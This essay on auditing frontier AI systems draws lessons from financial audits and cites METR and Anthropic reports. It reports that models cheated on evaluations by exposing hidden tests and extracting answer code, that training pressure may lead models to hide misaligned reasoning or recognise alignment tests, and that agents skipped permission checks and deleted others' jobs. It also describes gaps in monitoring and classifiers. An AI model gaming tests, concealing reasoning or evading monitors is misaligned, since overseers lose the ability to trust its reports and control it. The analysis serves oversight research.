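Corrections can produce the same slant even when each one is accurate. Journal of Accountancy's *The Auditor's Objectivity Vis-à-vis Material Misstatements* (2001) summarizes an economic model by the accounting researchers Boritz and Zhang, in which auditors want to please their clients but also to follow professional standards and stay within budget. When the auditor wrongly concludes that the accounts contain a serious misstatement, the client pushes for more work until the mistake is gone. Clients don't push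 back on mistakes that flatter them, so the auditor, to stay within budget, lets those mistakes grow as large as the standards tolerate. Nearly all the remaining errors overstate the company's value, so an investor who owns shares in many companies cannot count on the errors canceling out.

Developers who correct drafts have a similar incentive. A company will quickly spot a sentence that wrongly says its monitor was off, but may miss one that wrongly says it was on. Each correction makes the draft more accurate, but the remaining errors tend to favor the company. A regulator reading audits of ten developers would then have the same problem as the investor.

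In deliberate shaping, someone writes the description so that the auditor will not find a problem. A single forged document can be enough. According to the finance paper *Corporate Fraud, Governance and Auditing*, fraud at Parmalat, an Italian food company, went undetected because in 2003 the auditing firm Grant Thornton accepted as genuine a copy of a forged fax supposedly from Bank of America. The fax showed credits and cash at a Parmalat subsidiary worth 36 percent of Parmalat's debt. An auditor of an AI system who relies on the developer's documents could make the same kind of mistake. Brundage and colleagues think auditors could rule out serious deception only at the highest of their four levels of assurance, which is not yet feasible.

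Outsiders can seldom tell from a published audit which of the three produced a gap. The distinction is still useful to the auditor, who can ask "which copies of the agent does this leave out?" without accusing anyone of lying.

### The published report as a joint product

*Conservatism and Auditor-Client Negotiations* (Antle and Nalebuff, 1991) analyzes how auditors and clients negotiate over a company's accounts before publication. *The Effect of Client Characteristics on the Negotiation Tactics of Auditors* (Hatfield, Agoglia and Sanchez, 2005) summarizes the theory that the accounts can be seen as the joint work of management and the auditor, and that their content depends on how the auditor negotiates. Officially, the accounts still belong to management, which signs a letter accepting responsibility for them.

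These negotiations are common. Hatfield and colleagues cite a 2001 survey by Gibbins and others in which 67% of audit partners said they negotiated with more than half of their clients, and all negotiated with at least some. Bargaining does not always make accounts worse. In a simulation, Hatfield and colleagues found that auditors changed tactics with difficult clients but ended up with much the same corrections.

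Antle and Nalebuff also concluded that auditors never issue a conservative report, which in accounting means one that leans toward a lower value for the company. This result depends on the assumption that auditors lose as much from understating a company's value as from overstating it by the same amount. McCracken (2002), in *An Extension of Anile and Nallebuff's Conservatism and Auditor‐Client Negotiations*, assumed instead that auditors lose more from overstating it, and found that they could then issue conservative reports. So which way a negotiated report leans depends partly on which mistake is worse for the auditor.

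This point probably applies to AI too. An evaluator may never learn that it understated a danger, but if it overstates one, the developer will object on reading the draft, and the evaluator may find it harder to get access next time. If false alarms hurt evaluators more than missed dangers do, their incentives are the reverse of those in McCracken's model, and negotiated reports on AI systems would tend to be too reassuring. This is an extrapolation, and evaluators also face pressure the other way, since a disaster soon after a favorable audit would badly damage their reputation. METR has also published disagreements with Anthropic while depending on it for access.

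But the timing makes this problem worse in AI audits. Accountants and their clients bargain over corrections after the auditor has found the errors, so an accountant who gives way too easily still has the evidence and can change course or explain the matter to a successor. When an AI auditor agrees to a system description before testing, the agreement affects which evidence the auditor will collect. If the description leaves out the research team, the auditor will have no findings about that team to defend when the two sides later discuss the draft.

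### A worked example

Whether the developer's help improves an audit depends on how much of the danger the agreed description leaves out. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a system could fail in 20 ways. Four are severe and together account for half of the expected harm (the harm each failure would do multiplied by its probability), and the other 16 account for the rest.

An auditor working alone looks at all 20 routes and has a 65% chance of finding each one. An auditor with a signed-off description gets detailed guidance on the 16 ordinary routes and has a 90% chance of finding each of those. But the description omits the four severe routes, and the auditor has only a 10% chance of finding each. On average, the two audits turn out as follows.

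| | Auditor alone | Auditor with the signed-off description |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary routes found, out of 16 | 10.4 | 14.4 |
| Severe routes found, out of 4 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| All routes found, out of 20 | 13 | 14.8 |
| Share of expected harm found | 65% | 50% |

With the developer's help, an auditor finds more problems than it would alone, but those problems account for less of the danger. Anyone who compared the two audits by counting their findings would therefore choose the worse one.

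To find the point at which the two audits are equally good, let *h* be the share of expected harm in the omitted routes. The auditor with the description finds 90% of the harm in the described routes, whose share is 1 − *h*, and 10% of the harm in the omitted ones. This equals the lone auditor's 65% when

0.9(1 − *h*) + 0.1*h* = 0.65

The left side simplifies to 0.9 − 0.8*h*, so *h* = 0.25 / 0.8, or about 0.31. The description helps if the omitted routes account for less than about 31% of the expected harm, and hurts if they account for more.

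Honest errors usually won't make the description worse than having none. If the developer forgets four of the 20 routes at random, those four will account for 20% of the harm on average, and the auditor will find 74% of the total. The description does worse than no description only if those four include at least three of the severe routes, which would happen by chance about 1.3% of the time.

Real omissions are less random than this. All four severe routes might pass through the same research team, so a developer that forgets to mention that team would omit all four. Omissions that suit the developer are also likely to include a disproportionate number of severe routes, because a serious weakness is more uncomfortable to write down than a trivial one. A developer could therefore leave out very few routes, without anyone acting in bad faith, and still push the audit past the break-even point.

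The break-even point moves with the auditor's abilities. If the auditor finds a fraction *a* of the harm alone, *b* of the harm in described routes and *c* of the harm in omitted routes, the break-even share is (*b* − *a*) / (*b* − *c*). Three changes to the example show what matters:

- **A weaker auditor.** If the auditor working alone would find only 40% of the routes, the break-even share rises to about 63%. The description then helps even though it omits half of the harm.
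- **Some time for independent searching.** If the auditor with the description can find 40% of the omitted routes instead of 10%, and still finds 90% of the others, the break-even share is 50%. The two audits in the example are then equally good.
- **A full independent search.** If the auditor finds 65% of the omitted routes, just as when working alone, the description cannot make the audit worse, whatever it omits.

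The drop from 65% to 10% causes all of the damage in this model. An auditor with an agreed description searches less thoroughly outside it than an auditor with no description would, because the agreed scope excludes those areas, checking the described routes uses up the time, or the auditor trusts the developer.

The example may overstate how much an auditor would find alone. Without the developer's help, an auditor might have no more than a 10% chance of finding a danger inside a team that nobody has mentioned. If so, the omission leaves the auditor no worse off than working alone, and the guidance on the other 16 routes is a clear improvement. The auditor would still find less than with a complete description, which would let them find 90% of all the dangers.

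Developer input is therefore most useful when a system is so complicated that outsiders would test it badly on their own. It is most harmful when the description omits a few severe risks that the auditor could have found, but the auditor spends all the available time on what the description covers. No auditor can calculate *h* in practice, because they would need to know what the developer left out. But the auditor can decide how much time to keep for looking elsewhere, if the agreement permits it.

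### Whether a signature makes the developer accountable

Defenders of sign-off can reply that a signature makes someone accountable. If an auditor alone writes a false description, the developer can say it never endorsed the text, but once the developer has signed, customers, regulators and perhaps courts can hold it responsible. The signer also has a reason to ask colleagues whether the description is right, which should catch some honest errors before testing starts.

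This is a good argument for having the developer sign something. Bijkerk and colleagues deliberately left fines out of their model, and suggested that rules combined with fines might curb exaggeration better than an auditor's scrutiny does. In the worked example, even imperfect accountability would change the result. If the need to sign led the developer to disclose two of the four severe routes, the omitted share of the harm would fall to 25%, and the auditor would find 70% of the total.

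Signing a description makes a company accountable only for what the description says. If a company signs the sentence "the official coding agent has a monitor" while a research team runs an unmonitored copy, the sentence is still true, so the company has little to be held accountable for. Accountability for false statements therefore deters forgery and invention much more than it deters convenient omission.

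A statement that nothing important is missing would cover more than a sign-off, and METR asked Anthropic for something close to one in its 2025 checklist. But a company can truthfully deny knowing about something it never looked for. When the answers stay private, as Anthropic's did, a reader who later learns of an undisclosed problem also cannot check whether the company denied it.

Accountability may also come too late. The forged fax at Parmalat led to the indictment of the Italian divisions of Grant Thornton and Deloitte & Touche, but only after the audit had missed the fraud. The threat of prosecution may make the next company and its auditors more careful. It protects much less against the catastrophes that AI auditors worry about, since some of those would leave nobody able to pay for the damage.

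A developer can be held accountable without approving the auditor's description. It can sign its own statement of the facts and answer for any falsehood in it, while the auditor writes a separate description and decides what else to examine.

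## System descriptions that developers confirm

On METR's assurance checklist, a developer confirms or denies what METR intends to assume, which is close to signing off on an auditor's description of its system. METR called the checklist new in the summer of 2025, when it had just used it with OpenAI to evaluate GPT-5. It then used a similar one with Anthropic for the sabotage report. Anthropic has since published a good deal about its own mistakes, so outsiders can now see how far they can rely on a developer's honest answers.

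### What the checklist asks

METR asked Anthropic to briefly explain each answer and to let its employees read the completed document, so that engineers would have a chance to spot any answer they knew was wrong. The ten assumptions fall roughly into four groups.

| Subject | What METR wanted to assume |
|---|---|
| Training | No training had quietly reduced the abilities that Anthropic's safety policy sets limits on; there was no known reason for the chain of thought to look misleadingly clear or innocent |
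| Hidden capabilities | The model had no surprising features that METR had not heard about; it did not do unusually large amounts of computation between one visible piece of text and the next; nobody had seen it underperform on purpose at any point in training, and monitoring that should have caught this was running; it had no abilities that depended on tools or settings METR lacked |
| Access | METR's access and information were good enough to get results close to the best seen inside the company; METR could read the raw chain of thought and not a summary |
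| Anything else | There was no known reason for the test results to be especially misleading; Anthropic had held back nothing essential for judging how dangerous the model's autonomous abilities might be |

The assumption about the chain of thought was that nobody had summarized or altered it; that Anthropic had not directly trained it to be legible or to win human approval; that the model had not lost reward for writing about scheming, deception or similar behavior; and that in practice the model's reasoning was no less legible or faithful than that of other language models.

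METR's conclusions depend on these assumptions because METR wants to know what a model could do, and a test shows only what it did on one occasion. A low score is weak evidence of low capability if the model was underperforming on purpose, or if Anthropic's engineers had a tool that doubled its performance. METR can look for deliberate underperformance by reading the chain of thought, as it did with GPT-5, but this assumes that the chain of thought is a fair record of the model's reasoning. METR reported that OpenAI's answers made it more confident that neither its capability measurements nor its monitoring results were misleading.

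Several of the assumptions concern only what the developer knows, such as that there is "no known reason" for the chain of thought to mislead. A developer that never investigated can truthfully confirm these. Others are about what happened, such as that the model received no negative reward for certain thoughts, and a developer can sincerely confirm those and still be wrong.

### The 2025 answer about training pressure

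Training pressure on the chain of thought is easiest to understand through reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score. Suppose a coding model writes in its chain of thought that it will fake a passing test, and then fakes it. A grader that sees only the code penalizes the model only when the cheating shows in the code. If the grader also sees the chain of thought and marks the model down for the admission, the model can improve its score either by cheating less or by admitting it less. Developers want the model to cheat less, but they can easily end up with one that just admits it less.

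In 2025, Anthropic first answered on a checklist that training had put negligible pressure on its model Claude Opus 4 to hide misaligned reasoning. It corrected this only after METR asked for details. Anthropic's answers remain private, but METR disclosed in its review that Anthropic had reported such pressure on the models "to a limited extent". Anthropic later published some information on the subject in the documentation for a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

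The correction mattered to METR's review. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so a deceptive motive would probably have shown up somewhere. METR replied that a model might learn not to write about such motives, especially if training had penalized it for writing about them. This was one of the three significant issues in the published review. Another was that Opus 4 might recognize alignment tests without mentioning it, which METR thought more plausible for similar reasons.

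Anthropic also had evidence that Opus 4 was not secretly reward hacking. Mentions of cheating in the chain of thought had fallen at the same rate as the cheating Anthropic caught in the code, and Anthropic argued that the mentions would have fallen faster if the model had been learning to hide its cheating. METR did not find this clear, and thought the pressure on the model's reasoning made the concern more serious.

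METR still agreed that the risk was low, mainly because Opus 4 was not very capable, so the original answer probably would not have led it to a wrong overall conclusion. But that answer would have weakened METR's grounds for two of its three most serious objections, and a similar mistake about a more capable model could do more damage.

METR's single interview with an employee who had not seen the answers is weak evidence that the answers were right. If one in ten of the relevant employees knew something that contradicted an answer, interviewing one employee at random would have a 10% chance of reaching someone who knew, and interviewing ten would have a 65% chance. Some of METR's interviewees were volunteers, so the true chance could be higher or lower.

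More interviews would not have helped if nobody at the company knew the answer was wrong. Interviews mostly test whether a company is telling the auditor what its staff believe. They are a good defense against lying, but the error about training pressure seems to have been honest. Anthropic found it by going back to the evidence.

### Leaks discovered in 2026

The question of training pressure came up again the next year. During reinforcement learning, Anthropic's graders were not supposed to receive a model's chain of thought when calculating its reward, but software errors sometimes passed it to them. Anthropic calls this leakage.

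The documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed one such error, which affected fewer than 0.01% of training episodes, mostly near the end of training. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed a second error in a risk update on Claude Mythos Preview. It had exposed the chain of thought in about 8% of episodes. That error had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 without anyone noticing.

An outside reviewer could therefore have worked from a wrong description of Opus 4.6 in the meantime. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed a version of Anthropic's report on that model that METR received on March 3, about a month before the second disclosure. If asked that day to confirm that it had found and fixed the leakage, Anthropic could have said yes in good faith.

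Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published on August 14, 2026, gave new estimates for several models. The second column below lists the figures as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz. The third column shows the chance that an auditor who looked at 100 randomly chosen training episodes would find at least one leak, which is 1 − (1 − *s*)^100, where *s* is the share of episodes with leakage.

| Model | Episodes with leakage | Chance of a leak among 100 episodes |
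|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% | more than 99% |

The leakage estimates are lower bounds, and the figure for Mythos Preview is below the 8% that Anthropic gave in April, so readers probably shouldn't rely much on the exact percentages. Anthropic's account of its earlier beliefs is more telling. It wrote that it had thought almost all sources of leakage were gone, and had then discovered more. New controls are meant to bring leakage below 0.1% of episodes, according to Webull, a trading platform that carries financial news. An auditor would need to check about 3,000 random episodes to have a 95% chance of finding a leak at that rate.

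According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic believes the leakage made Mythos Preview's chain of thought substantially less useful for monitoring. The evidence comes from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a hidden task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic saw no evidence that the model's written reasoning had become less faithful. Mowshowitz thinks the damage will extend to future models and doubts that the problem is fully fixed, since Anthropic keeps finding new instances.

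Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, describes it as among the most capable models the company has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing covert tasks undetected. Anthropic calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, and leakage may not be the cause.

The sharpest criticism came before the August figures, in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). It was published by Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned. Redwood argued that Anthropic should have changed its process after the first software error so that the same kind of mistake could not happen again. Its larger worry was that if a company cannot be confident that its training went as planned, nobody can have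 much confidence in the safety assessments it bases on that training.

Redwood also estimated how hard the leaks would have been to catch, in an appendix it described as wild speculation. It thought that checking 100 random examples of exactly what the graders received would likely have revealed the 8% error, if the checker knew that the chain of thought was not supposed to be there. Another method is to change only the chain of thought in an episode and see whether the reward changes. Redwood guessed that someone could have noticed the error in the earlier models within a few hours of work, and that building a fairly reliable process for catching such errors would have taken a couple of weeks. It acknowledged that a sample of 100 would have had little chance of finding the first, much rarer error.

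Redwood noted that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on the chain of thought, so protecting it was not a top priority. Redwood did not take these errors as representative of Anthropic's safety work, and thought the company tried harder with the more central parts of its safety plan. One contributor also guessed that Claude models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models mostly for reasons other than these errors, such as that they sometimes think in the answer itself, where training does affect the reasoning. If this is right, METR would have a chain of thought that is less informative than it looks even if there were no leakage.

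The Opus 4 case seems to have had a different cause from the later ones. Redwood attributes it to unclear priorities at Anthropic about whether to avoid training against the chain of thought at all. A company will struggle to say reliably whether training followed a rule if its staff don't agree that the rule exists.

### Eleven months without the biological filters

The August report also disclosed a safeguard failure unrelated to the chain of thought. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that block a conversation if the model seems to be helping someone make a biological weapon. For about eleven months, from the first release of models with this protection in May 2025 until April 2026, no classifier checked conversations on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers.

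The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors were responsible for vetting them, and many vendors had no screening that could have stopped even the less sophisticated of the two kinds of attacker Anthropic worries about. Anthropic thought one of its vendors could probably have hired such a person before April 2026.

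The cause was a software flag meant for internal use, which turned off the blocking. It also turned off the logging, so the flagged traffic never reached any of Anthropic's review systems. The company could find out what had happened only from the raw transcripts.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the human participants had written during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from people whose job was to try to break the safeguards, and 62 from elsewhere. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the rest, chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

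This is fairly reassuring about the past, although it depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right transcripts. But Anthropic concluded that other problems of the same kind were now more likely to exist without its knowledge. It also corrected its previous risk report, from February 2026, which had not treated the feedback platforms as a possible source of risk and had rated the risk "very low". Anthropic now rates the risk at that time as "low".

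In April, an outside tip revealed a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

### Why a sincere signature would not have helped

Suppose that in February 2026 an auditor had asked Anthropic to confirm the sentence "biological classifiers run on all conversations with people outside the company". Anthropic would presumably have asked the classifier engineers, who would have checked their logs and found nothing wrong. The logs did not include the unprotected conversations, because the same flag had removed both the classifiers and the log records. Anthropic would then have signed a false description without anyone lying.

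The signature would probably have made things worse by giving the auditor a reason not to test the routes by which outsiders reach the models. Without it, an auditor might have set aside a day to send a test question through each route, and could have found the gap on the first afternoon. The developer's confirmation was also least reliable where the auditor most needed it, because the company wasn't checking routes that nobody there was thinking about.

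The same can happen with monitoring. In the earlier example of the coding agent, the system description did not mention that a research team had switched off the monitor. The August report describes a similar real incident. According to Mowshowitz, an Anthropic employee whose use of AI was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task that involved starting other agents on computers with access to very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, those agents skipped the usual permission checks and nobody monitored them. Anthropic noticed only because one of the agents deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident. Its monitoring still does not cover all employees or all use of such computers.

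The statement "Anthropic monitors its agents" would have been true but would have given an auditor very little information. The August report is far more specific, and its level of detail gives an auditor claims to test. One monitor reads a 25% sample of potentially consequential actions by the most common coding agents, while the sample for some other internal traffic is 0.2%. Researchers read about 50 of the most worrying cases a week. The report acknowledges that a model could in principle predict some of the gaps, and that there are simple ways to turn the monitoring off. A METR employee who looked for further weaknesses found several new ones, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

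Auditors have had more success asking for records than asking for confirmation. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, and the company came across them in August while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

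If METR had instead asked Anthropic in early August to confirm that there had been three incidents, Anthropic would have done so. METR did not find the fourth incident or the evidence about training pressure in 2025. In both cases the developer found its own mistake because someone outside wanted to see more than the answer. This benefit of an audit is underrated and takes little effort to get, but it depends on the developer looking properly and reporting what it finds.

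Reviewers can't always question the developer about its system. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal version of the August report when they reviewed one part of it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it asked for no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. By contrast, METR's review of another part of the report drew on extensive non-public data. A reviewer who has only the report can find a weak argument in it, as METR has often done, but has almost no chance of finding a software flag that the report's writers don't know about.

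As a different check, Anthropic gave an instance of its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft section on misalignment left out or misrepresented what the company knew. The 24-minute review found the section candid overall but part of it "more reassuring than the full record supports", and criticized Anthropic for completely redacting an important incident. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. An AI reviewer can read much more of a company's records than a visiting auditor can, which helps it find omissions. But this one was reviewing an assessment of Claude models, including itself, and it couldn't have found anything that the records didn't contain.

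Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing failures that outsiders would probably never have discovered, which it did partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gaps. The Next Web observed that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Mowshowitz was alarmed by several of the failures but still counted the report as modestly good news, assuming that Anthropic had not left out the worst. The disclosures don't show that Anthropic's descriptions are less accurate than those of other developers, since a company that has published no corrections may have made fewer mistakes or may not have looked for them.

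### SOC 2 reports

Business customers often ask a software company for a SOC 2 report before trusting it with their data. A SOC 2 examination follows standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, and the company's own description of its system is central to it.

The company's management writes the description, which explains what the service does, which software, people and procedures it depends on, and which controls protect the data. Management also signs an assertion that the description is accurate and that the controls are suitable. An independent accountant then gives an opinion on both. In a Type 1 report the opinion concerns a single date, while in a Type 2 report the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months.

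Management decides which of the company's services the examination covers. The examination always covers security, but management chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the reliability of processing. It can also exclude the controls of a supplier, such as a cloud computing company, as long as the description says so. A customer who sees only that a company "has a SOC 2" may not realize that the report covers a different product from the one they are buying.

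SOC 2 requires the accountant to audit the system description by comparing it with the real system. The accountant inspects records, watches procedures and questions staff, and can issue a qualified opinion if the description omits or distorts relevant information. This is a significant advantage over an arrangement in which the auditor relies on a description without checking it once both sides have agreed to it.

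Whether this would have caught Anthropic's classifier gap depends on what management included in the system description. If the description had covered every way outsiders could reach the models, an accountant testing the classifiers would have had to take a sample from the feedback platforms, and might well have noticed that those platforms had no classifier records. If it had covered only the products that Anthropic sells, the accountant could have done excellent work and still issued a clean report. The February risk report did not consider the feedback platforms, so the second outcome seems more likely.

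SOC 2 also benefits from familiar subject matter. Accountants have examined thousands of companies' password rules and backup procedures, so they know roughly what a complete description looks like. Nobody has comparable experience with descriptions of how a company trains an AI model.

### Facebook's privacy assessments

In 2011 Facebook settled US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charges that it had told users they could keep their information private and then repeatedly allowed it to be shared. The order required Facebook to run a comprehensive privacy program and to have an independent professional assess it every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to do the assessments.

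PwC's assessments started from a written assertion in which Facebook's management described the privacy program and stated that its controls were effective. PwC tested controls and gave an opinion on the program as management had described it. For the two years up to February 2017, PwC concluded that the controls worked well enough to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' privacy.

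During those two years, Facebook learned that the maker of a personality quiz had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. The quiz had also collected data on the friends of people who took it. When the story became a scandal in 2018, Facebook said up to 87 million people might have been affected. The published version of PwC's assessment was heavily redacted, so outsiders could not tell what PwC had known about the matter.

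PwC was asked to assess the controls in Facebook's program, not to search for every misuse of data, and reasonable controls can still fail, so this does not by itself prove that PwC did bad work. But the FTC later alleged that Facebook had broken the 2011 order, partly by doing too little about apps that it knew were violating its rules. The main danger was what outside developers did with data once they had it. An assessor testing the controls that management chose could easily report that each one worked without checking whether they were enough to deal with that danger.

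Under a new order in 2019, which came with a $5 billion penalty, the assessor must now base its assessments on its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, and not primarily on assertions by Facebook's management. The order also forbids Facebook from misrepresenting facts to the assessor.

The word "primarily" allows some reliance on what management says, and probably has to, because an assessor cannot work without asking management questions. But under the new order, a finding can no longer rest mainly on a statement by management. The ban on misrepresentation does less to address honest mistakes, because a company that believes a false description is not trying to mislead anyone.

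Under the same rule, an auditor of Anthropic's training could still have asked whether the graders ever saw the chain of thought, but would have had to sample what the graders received before relying on the answer. A sample of 100 episodes would almost certainly have exposed the leak of chains of thought to graders in Mythos Preview's training. The leak was much rarer in Opus 4.6's training, so the auditor would probably have needed well over a thousand episodes to find it.

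## Test setups that developers supply or approve

An auditor with an accurate description of a system still needs a test setup. The developer often makes several of the setup choices, because it supplies the model and usually knows best how to run it. Each choice can change the result substantially.

### How each choice moves a score

Much of the public evidence comes from OpenAI, and the examples below are drawn from three documents. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) advises outside evaluators on how to design and report tests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe the experiments that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, its downloadable model, before release. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) is about its scores on a set of puzzle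 games.

| Choice | What differed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A near-final gpt-oss or the released one | Similar abilities, but scores that are not exactly comparable |
| Refusals | gpt-oss as released, or retrained to comply and to do better at biology | From 0 to above the human expert level on one biology test |
| Tools and memory | Whether GPT-5.6 Sol kept its earlier reasoning and a summary of old moves | 38.3% instead of 13.3% on the public puzzle games |
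| Instructions | Whether Apollo let GPT-5.5 know that high scores might block its release | Clear signs that the model suspected an alignment test in 52% of samples instead of 0% |
| Budget | 100 million tokens (small chunks of text) instead of 10 million in simulated cyberattacks | Up to 59% better, and still improving |
| Scoring | Whether GPT-5.4 got credit for tasks on which it had cheated | A time horizon of about 13 hours instead of 6 |

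The most extreme result is in the refusals row, where gpt-oss scored zero on that biology test because it declined to answer. Anyone who downloads the model can train the refusals away. Wallace and colleagues brought refusals close to 0% with a little extra training that rewarded the model for complying, and this did not harm its general abilities. An auditor who tested only the released version could have wrongly reported that the model lacked the knowledge to answer.

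A larger budget doesn't always raise scores. Wallace and colleagues had several copies of gpt-oss answer each biology question and took the most common answer, but scores did not improve. An auditor therefore can't use a formula to correct for a small budget and has to run the larger test. OpenAI recommends reporting the result as a lower bound if scores are still rising at the largest budget tried.

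Developers can determine parts of a test setup without discussing test methods. For example, a company that gives testers three days and a modest usage allowance has probably lowered its system's scores on long tasks.

### One model with three time horizons

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon. METR records how long each task in a collection takes a human, runs an AI agent on the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which the agent would succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours.

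When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had run in the same harness (the software that gives a model its tools, instructions and memory). METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. On another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

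METR then calculated the time horizon in three ways. If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's standard rule, the estimate is 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If METR discards the runs with cheating, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work. If cheating counts as success, the estimate is over 270 hours, which is far beyond the range METR's tasks can reliably measure. METR gave no interval for this estimate.

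The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and there are good objections to all three. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the run as a failure may understate what the model can do. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it never did. Discarding it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR also thinks the prompts in the harness and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have changed all three estimates.

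OpenAI had to approve the post, but METR published all three results, none of which it considered robust. It still concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend in AI and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR owned the tasks and the scoring rule, but they did not produce a clear result, so it had to rely partly on OpenAI's figures.

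Agreeing on a scoring rule in advance prevents either side from picking the most convenient rule after seeing the results. But if METR and OpenAI had agreed to publish only the standard figure, readers would have seen 11.3 hours with a fairly ordinary interval and no sign that the measurement had failed. An auditor can commit to one rule for the headline figure and still report how much the result depends on that rule.

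### When the developer knows how to run the model

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple two-dimensional games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in the official test. This puzzled OpenAI because the model had done well at much more complicated games.

OpenAI found two causes in the harness. After each move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's products keep the reasoning and summarize old material, and OpenAI trains its models to work that way. When OpenAI ran the public games with both features on, the score almost tripled and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

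An outside tester could have noticed that the harness was discarding reasoning, but the developer was in a much better position to know how much this would matter for its model. This is the best argument for letting developers contribute to test setups. A tester who runs a model badly will underestimate its abilities, and in a test for dangerous abilities, underestimating is more harmful than overestimating.

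ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, replied that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons between models fair, according to The Decoder. It has since begun to report both kinds of result. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that uses OpenAI's own memory management features. With the standard harness, the score fell to 17.5% when testers set reasoning to "low", while with the adapter it never fell below 96.7%. A tester who used the standard harness at the "low" setting would have reported 17.5% for a model that could solve almost everything, and would have paid about twice as much for the run.

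The gap remained with the next model. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%, but only with a special setup. With the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quoted in November.

Both scores are correct, but they measure different things. OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of claim in its playbook. To show the most a system can do, testers need the strongest setup that a capable user could reasonably build. To show that one system outperforms another, they need to use the same tasks, scoring and budget for both. To show that safeguards hold, they need to try the strongest attack that a realistic adversary could mount. The standard score is suited to comparing systems, while the 100% score is more relevant to someone worried about what GPT-6.2 Astra could do in capable hands.

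OpenAI says it now gives evaluators specific guidance on bringing out its models' full abilities. It also asks them to use Codex, its coding agent, as a "common floor", meaning they should run at least a baseline test through the interface customers are likely to use. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received a Codex setup guide written for outside assessors. METR mentions the guide without describing it, so readers can't tell how much it affected the tests.

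A developer's motives for helping depend on the test. High scores on puzzles help sell a model, and OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with a summary that includes the 99.9% but not the 62.7%. A high score for planning biological attacks would attract few customers, so a developer has much less reason to look for two settings that would triple it. An auditor who waits for advice may never hear about those settings.

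For claims about the most a model can do, a fairly simple solution is for the auditor to run the developer's setup as well as its own. Only the best result counts, so adding a setup can't lower the estimate, apart from chance. The developer's advice does harm when its setup replaces the auditor's or uses up the time the auditor needed for its own. OpenAI's word "floor" is a good one if both sides take it to mean a minimum.

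The solution doesn't work for claims about how a model tends to behave. If a model cheats in 5% of runs under one prompt and 30% under another, neither figure is the best estimate of the model's honesty. The developer may sincerely believe that the prompt that led to less cheating is more realistic. OpenAI's playbook leaves open how outsiders should evaluate such tendencies. Until there is a good method, an auditor should probably report results under several prompts and identify any that the developer chose.

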